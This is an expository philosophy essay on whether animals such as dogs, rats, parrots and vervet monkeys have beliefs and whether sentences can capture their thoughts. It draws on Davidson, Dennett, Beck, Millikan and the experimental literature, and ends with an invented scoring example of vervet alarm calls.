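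Armstrong doesn't need the exact sentence. If "The dog believes that the cat is up the oak" correctly identifies the cat, the tree and roughly the right relation between them, we learn something true about the dog. Davidson would reply that without a large network of beliefs, nothing makes the dog's belief about a cat rather than, say, the surface of a cat. But the dog has followed one animal across the yard and would presumably chase it again if it came down from the maple. That is good evidence about which animal the dog is after, though it doesn't settle every question about what the dog takes a cat to be.

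### A dish of beef

Dennett thinks it is a mistake to look for the exact sentence at all. He imagines a dog looking at its dinner. We might say it thinks its dish is full of beef. But that differs from thinking that the bucket is full of beef, that the plate is full of calves' liver, or that the red, tasty stuff in the thing it usually eats from isn't the usual dry stuff. No English sentence seems exactly right. It may then seem that either dogs don't think or we can't know what they think.

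Dennett accepts neither conclusion. In his view, English "cuts too fine" because it makes us choose between "dish" and "bucket" even if the dog draws no such distinction. The philosopher Paul Churchland had compared sentences to the numbers we use to measure weight. A thing that weighs 144 grams also weighs 2 × 72 grams, and nobody argues about which is correct. Dennett compares sentences to money instead. If a goat is worth $50, there is no exact exchange rate for working out what it was worth in ancient Athens. The goat still does have a value to its owner, which we can estimate from what she would trade it for.

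This analogy is a good reason to reject step 4. Just as a goat can be worth something without having an exact price in ancient drachmas, a dog can think without any sentence exactly matching its thought. The goat also has no definite value that a better economist could discover. If "definite content" in step 1 means content as precise as an English sentence, the dog can have a belief without it.

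Dennett also claims that we could describe the dog's thought completely, with "no mysterious residue". To do this, we would need to find out how the dog sorts things and how these ways of sorting work together. We could replace the beef with liver, put it in a bucket, move the bucket to another room, or fill the usual dish with dry food. We might find that the dog treats beef and liver alike and will eat from any container, but expects food only in one corner of the kitchen. None of the four English sentences includes these facts, so a description that did would be more informative, even though it wouldn't share the content of the dog's thought.

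One difficulty is how to describe mistakes. If Fido's concept covers everything he treats as a bone, as Stich supposes, it covers the plastic bone, and Fido can never wrongly take something for a bone. But a thought has to be capable of being wrong. We could look for evidence of a mistake in what Fido does next. If he chews the plastic bone once and then ignores it, he probably made a mistake, but perhaps he didn't if he gnaws it happily all afternoon. There may be cases in between that no experiment could decide. Dennett can say that there is nothing more to know in those cases, but he needs an argument that we haven't just failed to find the answer.

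Davidson's *Representation and Interpretation* raises another difficulty. He imagines somebody building a molecule-by-molecule copy of a real person. The builder might know every physical fact about the copy without knowing what it thinks. Davidson compares this to counting animals as they go past while too sleepy to remember the words "sheep" and "goat". You could correctly list the sheep as animals 1, 2, 4, 5 and so on, but the list wouldn't tell you what sheep have in common or whether the next animal is one. Similarly, a list of everything that happens in the dog's brain might not tell us which events amount to expecting beef. A complete description would therefore need words such as "expects" and "mistakes for" as well as the vocabulary of biology. Dennett's account of how a dog sorts things can include such words, but we would then be interpreting the dog as well as recording facts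 about its body.

Dennett also writes that such a description could tell us as much about the dog's thoughts as conversation ever tells us about another person's. This claim is more plausible and much more modest. After talking to Ana about the train for a few minutes, her friend still doesn't know exactly what she was thinking when she looked at the clock. A description of the dog's thoughts could tell us that much and still leave something out. It also wouldn't let us think the dog's thought or know how the beef smells to a dog. Dennett hasn't shown that a description would leave nothing out, but even a partial description is enough to show that the dog thinks something.

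### Ants, rats and hungry cats

There must still be a difference between a thinking animal and a machine that merely seems to think. Davidson imagines someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and explains a missile's path by saying that it wants to destroy an airplane. This might be the best explanation the person has, but it is wrong. Perhaps people who explain dogs' behavior in terms of beliefs are in the same position.

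Starzak and Newen suggest a test we can apply before we know what an animal believes. A belief can lead to many different actions, depending on what else the believer thinks and wants. If Harry believes that the sun is shining, he may go to the beach to get a tan or stay at home to avoid skin cancer. By contrast, some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest whenever they detect the smell of oleic acid. Once we know an ant has detected it, we know roughly what the ant will do. The piping plover, a bird that lures predators away from its nest by pretending to have a broken wing, is a more complicated case. It can learn that a particular person is harmless. But once it identifies something near the nest as a predator, it always puts on the same performance, so the information is still tied to one kind of action.

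Starzak and Newen describe rats in an eight-armed maze that learned where to expect chocolate at midday if they had found ordinary food in a certain arm that morning. The rats combined information about the kind of food, the place and the time of day, and adjusted when the arrangement changed. Starzak and Newen attribute to a rat the belief that, given ordinary food in arm 2 in the morning, "I will find chocolate in arm7 at midday". The experiments are good evidence that rats connect food, place and time, but weaker evidence for the rest of the sentence. For instance, they don't show that a rat thinks of itself as "I". Starzak and Newen would accept this, because they regard such reports as approximate and relative to what the species can do, and a five-year-old who learned the same rule would understand far more by it.

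Starzak and Newen conclude that a mental state can be more or less like a belief, because information can be tied to behavior more or less tightly. This view fits the animals better than a strict division between those that think and those that don't. It leaves open how flexible an animal has to be before we should call its states beliefs, and they don't think there is a sharp line.

In *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, Curry (2023) thinks that "belief" refers to two things. One is a pattern of acting, reacting, thinking and feeling as if the world were a certain way, which is what people usually mean when they talk about one another's beliefs. The other is an inner state that some scientists posit as a cause of behavior. At 7:28 one evening, Curry's cats were meowing desperately because they believed it was dinner time, although dinner was at nine. Curry is confident that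 the cats had the pattern, but thinks scientists should wait for better evidence before deciding whether they had the inner state.

On this view, a cat and a person can both believe that it is dinner time, each in its own style. The person complains in words, while the cat whines and rubs against somebody's legs. The sentence only has to fit the pattern well enough. One drawback is that the fit depends on what the person reporting the belief expects of a believer, so two people could watch the same cat and disagree without either having missed anything. Readers who want to know what is happening inside the cat will also feel that Curry has left out the interesting part. He doesn't claim to have answered that question, but he shows that we can talk sensibly about what the cat believes before anyone answers it.

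Dale Jamieson, in a chapter of a collection edited by Lurz (2009), sees the problem as a conflict between two widely accepted claims, that many animals think and that we can't reliably say exactly what they think on a particular occasion. One response is interpretivism. In Curry's version, to have a belief is to fit an interpreter's idea of what believing it involves. Jamieson suggests that anyone attracted to interpretivism should reconsider how philosophers describe the mind, because the idea of content is a metaphor. The metaphor can make a thought sound like a box with a particular object inside, so if we can't name the object, we suspect that the box is empty. The conflict goes away if an animal can think about something without having a thought as definite as a sentence.

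### The cost of insisting on an exact sentence

Step 4, that a belief has no definite content if no sentence expresses it exactly, is false if "definite" means only as definite as a belief has to be. If "definite" means as precise as an English sentence, the false premise is step 1 instead, because a belief doesn't need to be that precise.

Requiring every real belief to have an exact sentence in our language would rule out many human beliefs too. Stich gives the example of a future scientist explaining to her students a theory unlike anything we know. We have no sentence for what she believes, yet it would be perverse to deny that she believes it. The requirement would also make whether a creature has beliefs depend on how much it resembles us, and Stich thinks such a distinction has no place in a mature science of behavior.

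We could instead require only that the believer have an exact sentence in some language of her own. The future scientist would pass this test and the dog would fail it. But then the argument assumes that only creatures with language have beliefs, which is what it was supposed to prove. The test would also exclude the person who recognizes a kind of pain whenever it returns but has no words for it.

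Fellows, in *Animal Belief*, defends a milder way of reserving literal belief for people. On this view, Mary can literally believe that there is a bone on the lawn. When Fido rushes up to a piece of bone-shaped plastic, he doesn't literally believe that it is a bone, but we may best explain his behavior by treating him as if he did. We then have to explain why treating him this way explains his behavior so well. We can do this for the missile, because its designers had the relevant beliefs and desires, but Davidson himself acknowledged that for dogs we often have no better explanation.

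Giving up the premise also has a drawback. Stich warns that if we can't specify the content of a belief, we can't readily say whether it is true. This is often less of a problem than it seems. We might say Malcolm's dog thinks the cat is up the oak, the oldest tree in sight or the tallest object in the yard. The cat is in the maple, so all of these candidate sentences are false, and the dog is wrong whichever comes closest to its thought. The problem arises only when some candidates are true and others are false. If somebody has buried a plastic bone in the yard, a belief that there is a bone there would be false, but a belief that there is a chewable thing there would be true.

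Stich concluded that the ordinary concept of belief doesn't determine whether states like Fido's are beliefs. We expect a belief to guide action in a certain way and to have content that we can state, and in people the two usually go together. Adapting a remark by his young son, he wrote of animals and beliefs, "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." His conclusion is more about the word "belief" than about dogs. Malcolm's dog is wrong about where the cat is, and that is enough for it to have a thought. That leaves the question of why English fits such thoughts so badly. Stich points to how little a dog knows, Dennett to the fine distinctions in English, and the philosopher Jacob Beck to the format in which animals think.

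## Do animals differ in what they think or in the form of their thinking?

English sentences may fail to fit a dog's thought about its bone because the dog has unfamiliar concepts, such as one that covers both bones and rubber toys. If so, English speakers could in principle invent words for those concepts. Beck thinks new words wouldn't be enough, because animals' thoughts have no parts that correspond to words.

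A difference in the form of thinking would be a difference of format, the way the parts of a representation fit together. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* mentions a photograph and a written description as examples of different formats. Both can represent the same street, but only the description consists of words in a grammatical order.

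### Sarah and the *Mona Lisa*

Beck describes a study of a chimpanzee called Sarah in *Human language stops us from understanding how animals think* (The Next Web, 2019). Sarah saw a person struggling to reach bananas and chose a stick over a key. When the person was stuck in a cage, she chose the key. The researchers concluded that she had the concepts of intention, belief and knowledge. Others doubted that these human concepts captured her point of view. She might have thought the person wanted the bananas, or only that a stick goes with food that is out of reach. Hundreds of later studies haven't settled how to describe what chimpanzees think about minds.

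Researchers taught Sarah a rudimentary language, but then they faced the puzzle of what her words meant, so her inability to talk doesn't explain why it was hard to say what she thought. "Why We Can't Say What Animals Think" (2013) is Beck's fullest statement of his view, and Danón examines it in detail in *El pensamiento animal y su expresión lingüística* (2016). Beck argues that experiments can often take the place of conversation. For example, we can find out whether someone prefers pears to apples by asking her or by offering her both on several occasions. Beck also doesn't think that scientists just need more time. In forty years they have learned a great deal about animal minds but, in his opinion, have come no closer to sentences that say exactly what animals think.

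Beck's own explanation starts from Quine's account of translation. Suppose some strangers accept the sentence "Schnee ist weiss". You learn little about its meaning from this, because it could state any one of many truths. But they also accept "Schnee ist kalt" and "Milch ist weiss", reject "Schnee ist rot", and agree to "Schnee!" only when there is snow about. Since the same words turn up in different sentences, you can make a good guess at what each word contributes. Beck concludes that we can translate sentences largely because we can translate words. If an animal's thought has no parts that match our words, we can't translate it in this way.

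Beck compares putting an animal's thought into a sentence to translating the *Mona Lisa*. "A woman is smiling slyly" is true of the painting, but there are many ways to smile slyly and she has only one of them. Beck argues that a list of the colors of thousands of dots in the painting would be instructions for reproducing it rather than a translation, because nothing in it refers to a woman. Similarly, someone could reproduce a newspaper's front page about income inequality by following instructions to press the T key, then the H key, then the E key, but those instructions would be about keys. Beck is claiming only that animals don't think in anything like human sentences, not that they think in pictures.

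However, we could describe the woman precisely instead of the paint, stating how far each corner of her mouth turns up, how wide her eyes are open, and so on for thousands of sentences. A long enough list could come as close as we like to being accurate in exactly the same circumstances as the painting. Beck's position is stronger if content includes how a representation presents things, as well as the circumstances in which it is accurate.

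### Approximate numbers

Psychologists have closely studied one nonverbal format. People and many other animals can tell roughly how many things they see or hear without counting, an ability researchers attribute to an approximate number system. Most of them think this system uses analog magnitudes, meaning that some quantity in the brain rises and falls with the number of things. Clarke (2023), in *Compositionality and constituent structure in the analogue mind*, compares this to keeping score at a football match by adding water to a team's bucket each time it scores. Pouring the two buckets together gives the total number of goals. But the amount added varies a little each time, so the water level shows the score only approximately.

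The system follows Weber's law, so the ease of telling two numbers apart depends on their ratio, not their difference. Telling 8 dots from 16 is easy because one number is twice the other, while telling 15 from 16 is hard. Telling 150 from 160 is just as hard because the ratio is the same, even though the numbers differ by ten.

A simple model shows why. Suppose an animal's estimates typically miss the true number by about 20% (their standard deviation). Most of its estimates of 8 then fall between about 6 and 10, and most of its estimates of 16 between about 13 and 19. These ranges don't overlap, so when comparing 8 with 16, the animal would pick the larger group about 99% of the time. Most of its estimates of 15 fall between 12 and 18, which is nearly the same range as for 16, so when comparing 15 with 16, it would be right only about 59% of the time.

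Recordings from monkeys' brains are consistent with this. Clarke and Beck's *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers* describes neurons that respond most to a particular number of items. A neuron tuned to seven often fires when the monkey sees six or eight items, and occasionally when it sees five or nine. The responses get less precise as the numbers get larger. Kirschhock and Nieder (2023) found the same pattern in crows producing set numbers of pecks, so it applies to an animal's own actions as well as to what it sees.

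Beck used approximate numbers to argue that some thoughts have a different structure from sentences. Gareth Evans had proposed that conceptual thoughts must meet a generality constraint. As Beck (2011) explains it in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*, anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. If Ana can think that her friend is late and that the waiter is rude, she can also think that her friend is rude and that the waiter is late. The words in the sentences that express these thoughts recombine in the same way.

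Beck's main example was pigeons comparing quantities, but Clarke explains the argument using an experiment by Xu and Spelke with six-month-old babies. Babies used to seeing 8 dots looked longer when 16 appeared, but not when 12 did. Babies used to 16 dots looked longer at 32 but not at 24. The babies seemed to need a ratio of about one to two to notice a difference. Such a baby could apparently represent that 8 is less than 16 and that 12 is less than 24. If these states met the generality constraint, the baby could also represent that 12 is less than 16. But the ratio of 12 to 16 is too close to one for the baby to tell them apart. Beck concluded that states like these don't recombine as conceptual thoughts do and therefore have nonconceptual content.

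Clarke replies that this misreads Weber's law. The ability to tell two numbers apart declines gradually as their ratio approaches one, with no sudden cutoff. In the simple model above, an animal comparing 50 dots with 51 would be right about 53% of the time. A hundred trials would be too few to distinguish this from guessing, but a few thousand would be enough. Sanford and Halberda found, over many trials, that human adults could tell 50 from 51 more often than chance. The researchers also compared a model in which the ability declines smoothly with one in which people guess when the ratio gets too close to one. The smooth model predicted the answers significantly better for 398 of the 410 participants.

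So a creature that can represent two numbers can probably also represent one as larger than the other, although it will often be mistaken. Clarke notes that Beck has acknowledged the problem with his reading of Weber's law. Sanford and Halberda's results remove Beck's reason for thinking that pigeons can't recombine numbers freely, but they don't prove that pigeons can, because the study tested only people.

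An analog state may even have parts that work rather like words. Clarke suggests that one part picks out a collection of dots and another gives its number, much as the subject and predicate do in "Those dots are six in number." It is less clear which predicate would be right. Someone who sees six dots might represent:

- exactly six, but sometimes get it wrong
- "sixish"
- a range from five to seven
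- a range in which some numbers are more probable than others

According to Clarke, the experiments fit all of these possibilities, and English can state each of them. Clarke and Beck think the system represents ordinary numbers, but in its own imprecise way. They compare it to taste, which represents sodium chloride as salty rather than as a compound of sodium and chlorine. "There are seven apples" might therefore pick out the right number but misdescribe how the system represents it. Similarly, "equiangular" picks out the right triangles but misdescribes how a pupil who has measured only their sides thinks of them. Approximate numbers are a good example of a nonverbal format, but not a clear case of a thought no sentence could express.

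### Thinking in maps

Like sentences, maps have parts that we can recombine. A mapmaker can put the same tree symbol in many different places. In "Thinking with Maps" (2007), the philosopher Elisabeth Camp argued that a creature could think systematically with maps, without anything like a language in its head.

Maps are more specific about where things are than sentences. "The nest is near the oak" doesn't give the distance or direction. On an ordinary map, the nest has to go in a particular spot, which fixes its distance and direction from the oak and everything else on the map. If the mapmaker moves one symbol, its distances from all the others change too. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town*, treat this as an important difference from language, where changing a word's position in a sentence need not change what the word contributes. But an ordinary map can't easily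 show that there is a nest in some tree or other, or that the nest isn't in the oak.

A bird that remembers six landmarks as if on a map remembers much more than "The nest is near the oak." We could state all fifteen distances between them in words and add the compass directions. These sentences would describe the nest and the trees rather than just explain how to draw a map, and they might be accurate in exactly the same situations as the bird's map. But the bird doesn't think in meters, and it doesn't have to put together fifteen separate thoughts. So maps give Beck a good case if content includes how a thought presents things, but a much weaker one otherwise.

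Experiments can sometimes show how an animal represents a place. Crelier (2020), in *Expresar en palabras el pensamiento animal*, describes an example that José Luis Bermúdez uses, in which rats learned to find food in a cross-shaped maze. The rats could have thought of the food's location as the end of a series of turns, or as a position relative to their own bodies, to the maze, or to the surroundings. Researchers can test the first possibility by leaving the food in place and starting a rat from a different arm, so that its usual turns would take it to the wrong place. The rats still found the food. Similar tests count against a position relative to the rat's body. Researchers can separate the two remaining possibilities by moving the maze within its surroundings, and Crelier reports that the evidence favors a position in the maze. He accepts that we can't credit a rat with the exact words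 we use for this, such as "coordinates", but the experiments still rule out three of the four descriptions.

### Informing and directing at once

The philosopher Ruth Millikan described another kind of mental state that English expresses badly. English grammar separates sentences that state how things are, such as "There is food here," from sentences that tell somebody to do something, such as "Come and eat." When a hen finds food and calls her chicks, her call does both. If there is no food, the call is mistaken, and if the chicks don't come, it has failed. Millikan called signals and mental states of this kind "pushmi-pullyu representations", after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end.

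"There is food here, so come and eat" only approximates the hen's call, because it has two parts and the call has one. Somebody who hears only "There is food here" has to combine it with a desire to eat before acting, whereas a chick that hears the call can simply run towards the hen. Millikan regarded states like the chick's as more basic than beliefs or desires, so she didn't think they were made by joining the two. The dog's thought about its bone may be similar. It was hard to say whether "I will fight for it" was a prediction or a decision, and perhaps a single state both registers the bone and prepares the dog to defend it.

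People can use one sentence both to state a fact and to direct someone. A father who calls "Dinner's ready!" is telling his children that dinner is ready and also telling them to come. Millikan's own examples include a parent who tells a child that "we don't eat peas with our fingers". But the father's sentence literally means only that dinner is ready, and a visitor who has already eaten can accept this without feeling that he must come to the table. English could add a verb form for information that is also a direction, as it has a form for commands. Millikan's examples therefore suggest that English currently lacks an exact sentence for some thoughts, but not that every possible language would.

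### Unfamiliar concepts as well

Beck doubts that unfamiliar concepts are the problem, for two reasons. First, people can master unfamiliar concepts, as when a scholar learns what Aristotle meant by *eudaimonia* or a physics student learns what an inertial frame is. If animals' concepts were merely unfamiliar, scientists should have mastered them by now. Second, the psychologist Susan Carey has collected evidence that animals share many basic representations with human infants, such as those of objects and of agents with goals. People keep these representations as adults, so they can hardly be foreign to us.

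Danón replies that a scholar can use *eudaimonia* correctly without having found an English expression for it. Translators often need long paraphrases, footnotes and prefaces, which, in Dennett's terms, describe what the Greek word means instead of expressing it. English speakers can also borrow the word, but an animal without a language has no word for us to borrow. As for Carey's evidence, Danón points out that our own early representations may be as hard to put into words as an animal's, because we had them before we had language and our later vocabulary may not fit them.

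Danón also uses the *Mona Lisa* against Beck. The word "woman" correctly describes the painting, though it leaves out much of what the painting shows. If animals' thoughts differed from sentences only in format, we should be able to find words that describe them just as generally and correctly. To show that this is difficult, Danón describes an experiment with vervet monkeys. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth waited until several females were sitting together with none of their young in sight, then played a recording of one youngster's cries from a hidden loudspeaker. Its mother tended to look towards the sound or approach it, while the other females tended to look at the mother.

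The monkeys evidently connected the mother with the youngster, but "She is its mother" implies too much, because they probably don't know that mothers give birth to their young or that a mother can be adoptive. "She is its relative" is more general, but it brings in the idea of a family with shared ancestors. Danón concludes that our more general words can be too broad in one way and too specific in another, which doesn't happen when we call the *Mona Lisa* a picture of a woman.

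This is good evidence that unfamiliar concepts are part of the problem, though Danón may give up on general words too early. "She goes with that youngster" implies nothing about birth or ancestry and still explains why the other females looked at her. The comparison with the *Mona Lisa* isn't quite fair either, because a person painted it for other people, so we would expect a human word to fit.

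Danón combines Beck's explanation with the one Beck rejects. Differences in format lead us to make a separate kind of mistake, about what else the animal can think. If we say that one chimpanzee thinks another is his superior, we may assume that he could also think the other is *not* his superior. We can always add "not" to a sentence, but it is controversial whether we can do the same to a picture or map. In a child's drawing, a triangle may be the roof of a house or the cone under some ice cream, depending on what is around it. Similarly, a dog may recognize from a whole pattern of posture, sound and smell that another dog is about to attack. "He thinks the other dog is angry" would then wrongly suggest that some part of the dog's thought means "angry" by itself and that he could apply it to a cat.

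Crelier is more optimistic than either of them and thinks we can put some animals' thoughts into words. His main example is the scrub jay, a bird that hides food and remembers what it hid, where and when. The jays prefer worms to nuts, but only if they can return before the worms rot. They can apparently think of the same worm as fresh or rotten, and of different insects as rotten. Crelier takes this ability to combine objects with properties as a sign of conceptual thought, and he considers "The jay thinks the worms are fresh" a good approximation of what the jay believes.

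He calls an attribution direct if it credits the animal with our own concepts, and indirect if it uses our concepts only to pick out what the animal is thinking, much as Armstrong's *de re* reports do. We can also cancel some of a word's usual implications. For example, we can say that a jay thinks of a worm as raw without implying that the jay knows about cooking.

Crelier disagrees with Beck less than he seems to, because he concedes that we probably cannot make direct attributions to animals without language. He has good evidence that we can describe a jay's thoughts with increasing accuracy, but Beck accepts that approximations are possible and was asking for a sentence that expresses the thoughts. Crelier also leaves aside nonconceptual thoughts, which are the kind Beck has in mind.

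### A language of thought without speech

Beck's argument would have less force if animals thought in something like sentences after all. According to the language of thought hypothesis, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor defended in 1975, much thinking uses mental symbols that combine as words do, even in creatures that can't speak. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues look for six features:

- The thought has separate parts, so that "pink" can drop out of "pink square" and leave "square" behind.
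- The parts can exchange roles, as in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".
- The thought applies a predicate to something, as "John smokes" does.
- There are symbols for logical words such as "not" and "or".
- The thinker can use the thought in many different inferences.
- The content can be abstract, such as "bottle" without any particular shape or color.

They claim only that the six features tend to occur together, not that a language of thought needs all of them. They also accept that minds use images, maps and analog magnitudes. They can therefore agree with Beck about those formats and still hold that some animal thoughts have word-like parts.

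Some of their evidence concerns abstract content. Bumblebees that had encountered objects only in the dark could recognize them in the light, so they must have connected what they felt with what they saw. Honeybees that had learned to pick the smaller of two numbers, such as two over five, also treated zero as smaller than six without any training on zero. Newborn chicks that had seen an object turn just 11.25 degrees later recognized it from new angles as reliably as chicks that had seen it turn all the way around.

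These results are impressive, but they don't show much about format. The approximate number system is supposed to be analog, yet it also works across the senses, since newborn babies can match the number of sounds they hear to the number of things they see. *Animal thought exceeds language-of-thought* (2023), a reply to Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, accepts that animals have complex mental representations but denies that abstract concepts best explain them.

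Experiments on logic are more relevant, because "not" and "or" are hard to show in a picture. The ancient philosopher Chrysippus told a story, which Nautilus retells, about a dog that follows a rabbit's scent to a fork with three paths. It sniffs two of them and finds nothing. In the traditional story, it then runs down the third without sniffing, as if it had reasoned that the rabbit had taken one of the three paths but neither of the first two.

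In a modern version, an experimenter hides a treat in one of two cups and shows the animal that one of them is empty. Many species then choose the other cup. But they could do so by thinking "maybe here" about each cup separately and dropping the empty one. Mody and Carey therefore used four cups. They hid one treat in the first pair and one in the second, then showed that one cup was empty. The other cup in that pair must contain a treat, whereas each cup in the second pair has an even chance of containing one. Someone who thinks "maybe here" about each cup separately has no reason to prefer the cup that must contain a treat. Children of two and a half passed the test with two cups, but only three- and five-year-olds passed with four.

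Griffin, an African grey parrot, passed a modified version of the four-cup test. Guessing would have found the cashew 33% of the time, but Griffin found it on nearly every trial and did better than five-year-old children. Olive baboons have also passed, though they did less well. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think the most straightforward explanation is that these animals have mental symbols for "not" and "or".

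A parrot might also succeed by adjusting its expectations. Each cup starts with a ½ probability of holding a nut. When one cup turns out to be empty, its probability falls to 0 and its partner's rises to 1, while the other two stay at ½. The parrot has to keep track of the fact that each pair contains one nut, but it doesn't need separate symbols for "or" and "not" that it could use in other thoughts. A defender of the language of thought could answer that keeping track of such a fact is just what "or" is for. The four-cup test can't distinguish between these explanations. To find out whether Griffin has a general symbol for "or", researchers would need to see it used in quite different problems. Popular Science's *Humans and animals can both think logically* raises the related worry that researchers often treat different logic tasks as tests of one ability when the tasks may depend on different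 mental processes.

Even if Griffin thinks in something like sentences, their parts need not match English words. "The nut is in this cup or in that one" may get the logic right even if Griffin has no idea that a nut is a seed or that people drink from cups. In that case, the problem would be that his concepts are unfamiliar to us, and a new word could help. To find out whether a new word would also help with the dog that sees another dog about to attack, we could test whether the dog can use part of that thought in other situations. If it can recognize the same mood in a cat or a person, expect that mood after a provocation and notice when it has passed, it probably has something like a word for the mood, even if "angry" isn't quite the right translation. If it responds only to the whole pattern of a snarling dog, its thought may have no part that a single word could translate.

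## What makes one sentence a closer approximation than another?

"I have this bone and will fight for it" seems closer to the dog's thought than "This bone is mine", even if no English sentence matches the thought exactly. A fraction is closer to the square root of 2 when the difference between them is smaller. With color words, researchers know which chip the speaker saw and can work out how well a listener would recover its color. But we can't calculate the difference between a sentence and a dog's thought, and we have no separate record of the thought to check the sentence against.

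### Sentences as a scale for thoughts

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, several philosophers, including Churchland, Davidson, Dennett and Stalnaker, began to argue that "believes that it's sunny" works much like "weighs ten grams". Matthews, who later developed the idea, outlines it in *Measurement‐Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes*. A bag of sugar weighs 1 kilogram, or about 2.2 pounds, but neither number is part of the bag. Weights form a family of properties, and once we choose a unit, each number picks out one member of the family. On the measurement view, beliefs also form a family, and we use sentences to pick out its members. Stalnaker's version of the analogy requires the family to have a structure of its own, which the sentences can mirror.

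Any scale also has features that the thing it measures lacks. Suppose it was 10°C yesterday and is 20°C today. Although 20 is twice 10, today isn't twice as warm, because in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 50 and 68. But a rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice as big as a rise from 10°C to 15°C in either system (18 degrees Fahrenheit against 9). A feature of the numbers reflects something about the temperature itself only if it is the same on every equally good scale.

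We can apply the same test to belief reports. An English speaker and a French speaker can both report Ana's belief that she will miss the train. Their reports differ in the number and order of words, so those features belong only to the scale. In both reports, the belief is true under the same conditions, conflicts with a belief that she will catch the train, and gives her a reason to look for her coat if she wants to get home. With a dog, it is harder to tell which features carry over, because its thought may have no parts that match our words and may be impossible to negate.

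The analogy with weight applies to sentences, but not to the propositions they express. A bag that weighs 1 kilogram also weighs 2.2 pounds, so the number depends on the unit. In the same way, the sentence we use to describe a belief depends on the language. The proposition does not, because a belief that was true in different circumstances would be a different belief.

The analogy also doesn't give us a measure of distance. If a letter weighs 144 grams, 140 is a better estimate than 150, and converting all three to ounces won't change that. Sentences have no such order. "The bucket is full of beef" and "The dish is full of liver" each differ by one word from "The dish is full of beef", and nothing in English determines which is further from it.

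### What does a leopard call mean?

Vervet monkeys' alarm calls make a good test case. *Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now* (Fischer, 2020) reviews forty years of research on them. In the 1960s, Tom Struhsaker observed vervets giving different calls to different predators. Seyfarth, Cheney and Peter Marler later played recordings of these calls to vervets in Amboseli National Park, Kenya, when no predator was around. When the monkeys were on the ground, at least one ran up into a tree in 8 of 19 trials with leopard calls, compared with 2 of 14 with eagle calls and 2 of 19 with snake calls. Snake calls made at least one monkey look down in 14 of 19 trials, while leopard calls did so in only one.

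Even so, *Vervets revisited* (Price, Wadewitz and colleagues) points out that it remained unclear whether a call referred to a kind of predator, a way of escaping or both. We could translate the leopard call as "Leopard!", "Danger on the ground!" or "Climb a tree!" If the call informs and directs at once, like the hen's food call, none of these translations is quite right.

Later research has made the calls seem less like words. Price and colleagues analyzed the original Kenyan recordings and could match 98.7% of the females' alarm calls to the right predator. When they added similar calls that females gave during fights, they could match only 71.4% to the right context, although the leopard calls remained distinctive. In South Africa, males bark both at leopards and during fights. The researchers could match about 75% of these barks to the right situation, but this was only marginally better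 than chance once they allowed for differences between individual males.

The listeners' responses vary too. Ducheminsky, Henzi and Barrett (2014), in *Responses of vervet monkeys in large troops*, studied two South African groups and found that the most common response to an alarm call was to look towards the sound. When the monkeys tried to escape, their response was as likely to be inappropriate for that predator as appropriate. The researchers suggest that larger groups and more distant calls may explain the difference from earlier findings. Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler (2023), in *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, played a male's bark to eight females, once during an aggressive encounter with a neighboring group and once when all was quiet. The females looked towards the loudspeaker for less time during the encounter, presumably because they already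 had an explanation for the bark. None ran to a tree or bush in any of the 16 trials.

Fischer argues that the calls have what the philosopher Paul Grice called natural meaning, as smoke means fire. She describes green monkeys in West Africa, close relatives of vervets, that responded to a drone with calls much like the vervets' eagle calls. The drone was new to them, so the link between aerial threats and this kind of call seems to be largely innate. If so, a caller may not be trying to tell anyone anything. But a monkey that hears a leopard call can still expect a leopard and be wrong. The listener therefore has a thought in the relevant sense, and we can ask which sentence comes closest to it.

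### Eight situations and three rankings

Suppose that one monkey gives the leopard call in each of the eight situations below. The situations and responses are invented. The listeners either climb or don't when they hear the call, and they either stay alert or relax once they have seen what caused it. Since a command isn't true or false, "Climb a tree!" gets a "yes" if climbing would make the listeners safer.

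| Situation | "Leopard!" | "Danger on the ground!" | "Climb a tree!" | Listeners stay alert | Listeners climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard on the ground, listeners below a tree | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Leopard on the ground, listeners already in a treetop | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Leopard in the only tree, listeners on the ground | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Cheetah on the ground, listeners below a tree | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
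| Lion on the ground, listeners already in a treetop | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Lion on the ground, listeners far from any tree | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Python in the grass, which could follow them up a tree | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Harmless warthog crashing through a bush | no | no | no | no | yes |

One way to measure how closely a sentence approximates a thought is to count the cases in which both apply or neither does. Suppose vervets that hear the call stay alert if what they see confirms what they thought, and relax if they decide it was a false alarm. They relax about the python because vervets have a different call for snakes. "Danger on the ground!" then agrees with their thought in six of the eight cases, "Leopard!" in five and "Climb a tree!" in four.

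This ranking depends on how we count the cases. If the case of a leopard in the only tree were three times as common as each of the others, we might count it three times, and "Leopard!" would beat "Danger on the ground!" by seven to six. Agreement is also too coarse a measure to separate "equilateral triangle" from "equiangular triangle", for instance.

A park ranger might care more about predicting what the monkeys will do. If she expects them to climb whenever a sentence gets a "yes", "Climb a tree!" gives the right prediction in seven cases and fails only for the warthog. "Leopard!" is right in four cases and "Danger on the ground!" in three. Both do worse than always predicting that the monkeys won't climb, which would be right in five cases.

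But this way of scoring underrates "Leopard!" and "Danger on the ground!" because nobody acts on one belief alone. A monkey that expects a leopard but is already in a treetop has no reason to climb. Suppose the ranger expects climbing only when the sentence applies and climbing would help. Then the ranger is right in six cases with "Leopard!" and in seven with "Danger on the ground!", as many as with "Climb a tree!" So how well a sentence predicts behavior depends partly on what else we assume the monkey knows and wants.

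Good predictions don't guarantee similar content either, as Davidson's example of the heat-seeking missile showed. With the real South African monkeys, "Look over there!" would probably have predicted more than any of the three sentences, but that doesn't mean it comes closest to what they thought.

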